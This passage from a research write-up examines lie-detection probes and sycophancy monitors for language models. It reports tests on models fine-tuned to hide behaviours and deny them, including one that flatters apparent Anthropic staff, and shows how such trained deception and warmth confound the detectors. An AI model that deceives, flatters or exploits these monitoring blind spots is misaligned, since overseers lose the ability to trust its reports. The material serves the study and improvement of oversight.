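Lie detectors perform poorly on fine-tuned models, which are the most relevant test. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first tested detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie. The detectors worked fairly well, and better on more capable models. The researchers then fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them, which produced 13 models. One version uncritically praised users who seemed to work at Anthropic. The table shows median results for three detectors, with balanced accuracy measured at a threshold set on ordinary text.

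| Detector | Ranking score, told to lie | Ranking score, trained to lie | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probe on the reply shows both problems from the worked example. Its ranking score fell, so it lost some of the signal. With bell curves like those above, a ranking score of 0.75 would still allow a balanced accuracy of about 68% at the best threshold. Its balanced accuracy was only 52%, so the threshold was also in the wrong place.

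Fine-tuning may not have caused all of this. The probe on the reply also did badly when the researchers produced one of the hidden behaviours with instructions instead of training, so it may not suit that kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, which suggests that training caused its later drop. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the fine-tuned models, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

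Cooney and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuned model may not be lying, because it may have come to believe what it says or have learned the reply as a reflex. Warm models raise the same difficulty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten sets of deceptive replies and found that the probes detect an intent to deceive more than any particular content. Such a probe might miss a warm model that softens the truth without anything resembling that intent. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results, finding that probes can detect sabotage as well as deception that a model never puts into words.

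### Warmth and emotion as a second signal

If warmth shifts the truth score, a monitor could measure the warmth and correct for it. With t for the truth score, w for the distance the activation has moved along the warmth direction, and ρ for the cosine between the two directions, the corrected score is

t′ = t − ρw

In the example, subtracting −0.22 × 2 adds 0.44 and restores the original error rates. This correction works only if the shift is the same for true and false statements, and it can't restore a truth signal that warmth has weakened.

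Warmth itself would be a much less accurate alarm than the truth probe, because most warm replies are correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 warm replies contain an error. An alarm that flags all 1,000 would be right about 20% of them. The truth probe with its scores shifted by −0.44 would flag 415 replies, of which 45% contain an error. With the shift corrected, it would flag 295, of which 57% contain an error.

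A monitor that flags warmth would also be triggered most often where kindness is appropriate, such as in conversations about grief or illness. It would not separate honest replies from flattering ones either, since the "loving" vector in Claude was active even when Claude told users something unwelcome.

A monitor that treats emotion as a warning of dishonesty could flag the more honest replies. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the MASK questions, honesty rose by 0.05 to 0.24 in all six versions of the models they tested. Desperate remarks produced the largest gains in Llama. Emotion lowered accuracy on a medical reasoning test, from 0.43 to 0.29 in the original Llama model, but partly because the model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A truth probe wouldn't detect these referrals, since they needn't contain anything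 false.

A monitor that read sycophancy would be more specific than one that read warmth. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for a graded signal of sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. They had a model rewrite each neutral reply three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They then broke the activations into component features and kept those whose average strength rose steadily with each step in one direction or the other.

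Even this signal has no obvious zero point. An AI judge gave the supposedly neutral replies a median sycophancy score of 8, so a monitor that uses a chatbot's usual manner as its baseline may miss a good deal of sycophancy. Some of the features also respond to style. One, according to its automatic label, detects formal salutations, which a polite and accurate letter would also contain.

A monitor could avoid flagging kindness by flagging only replies that accept a user's claim when the model represents that claim as false. It would flag a cold "Yes, London" but not a gentle correction. This wouldn't help with the medical questions on which warm training raised errors most, because the user made no claim to check. The monitor would have to check the model's own answer instead, which it could do only if the model still represented the right one.
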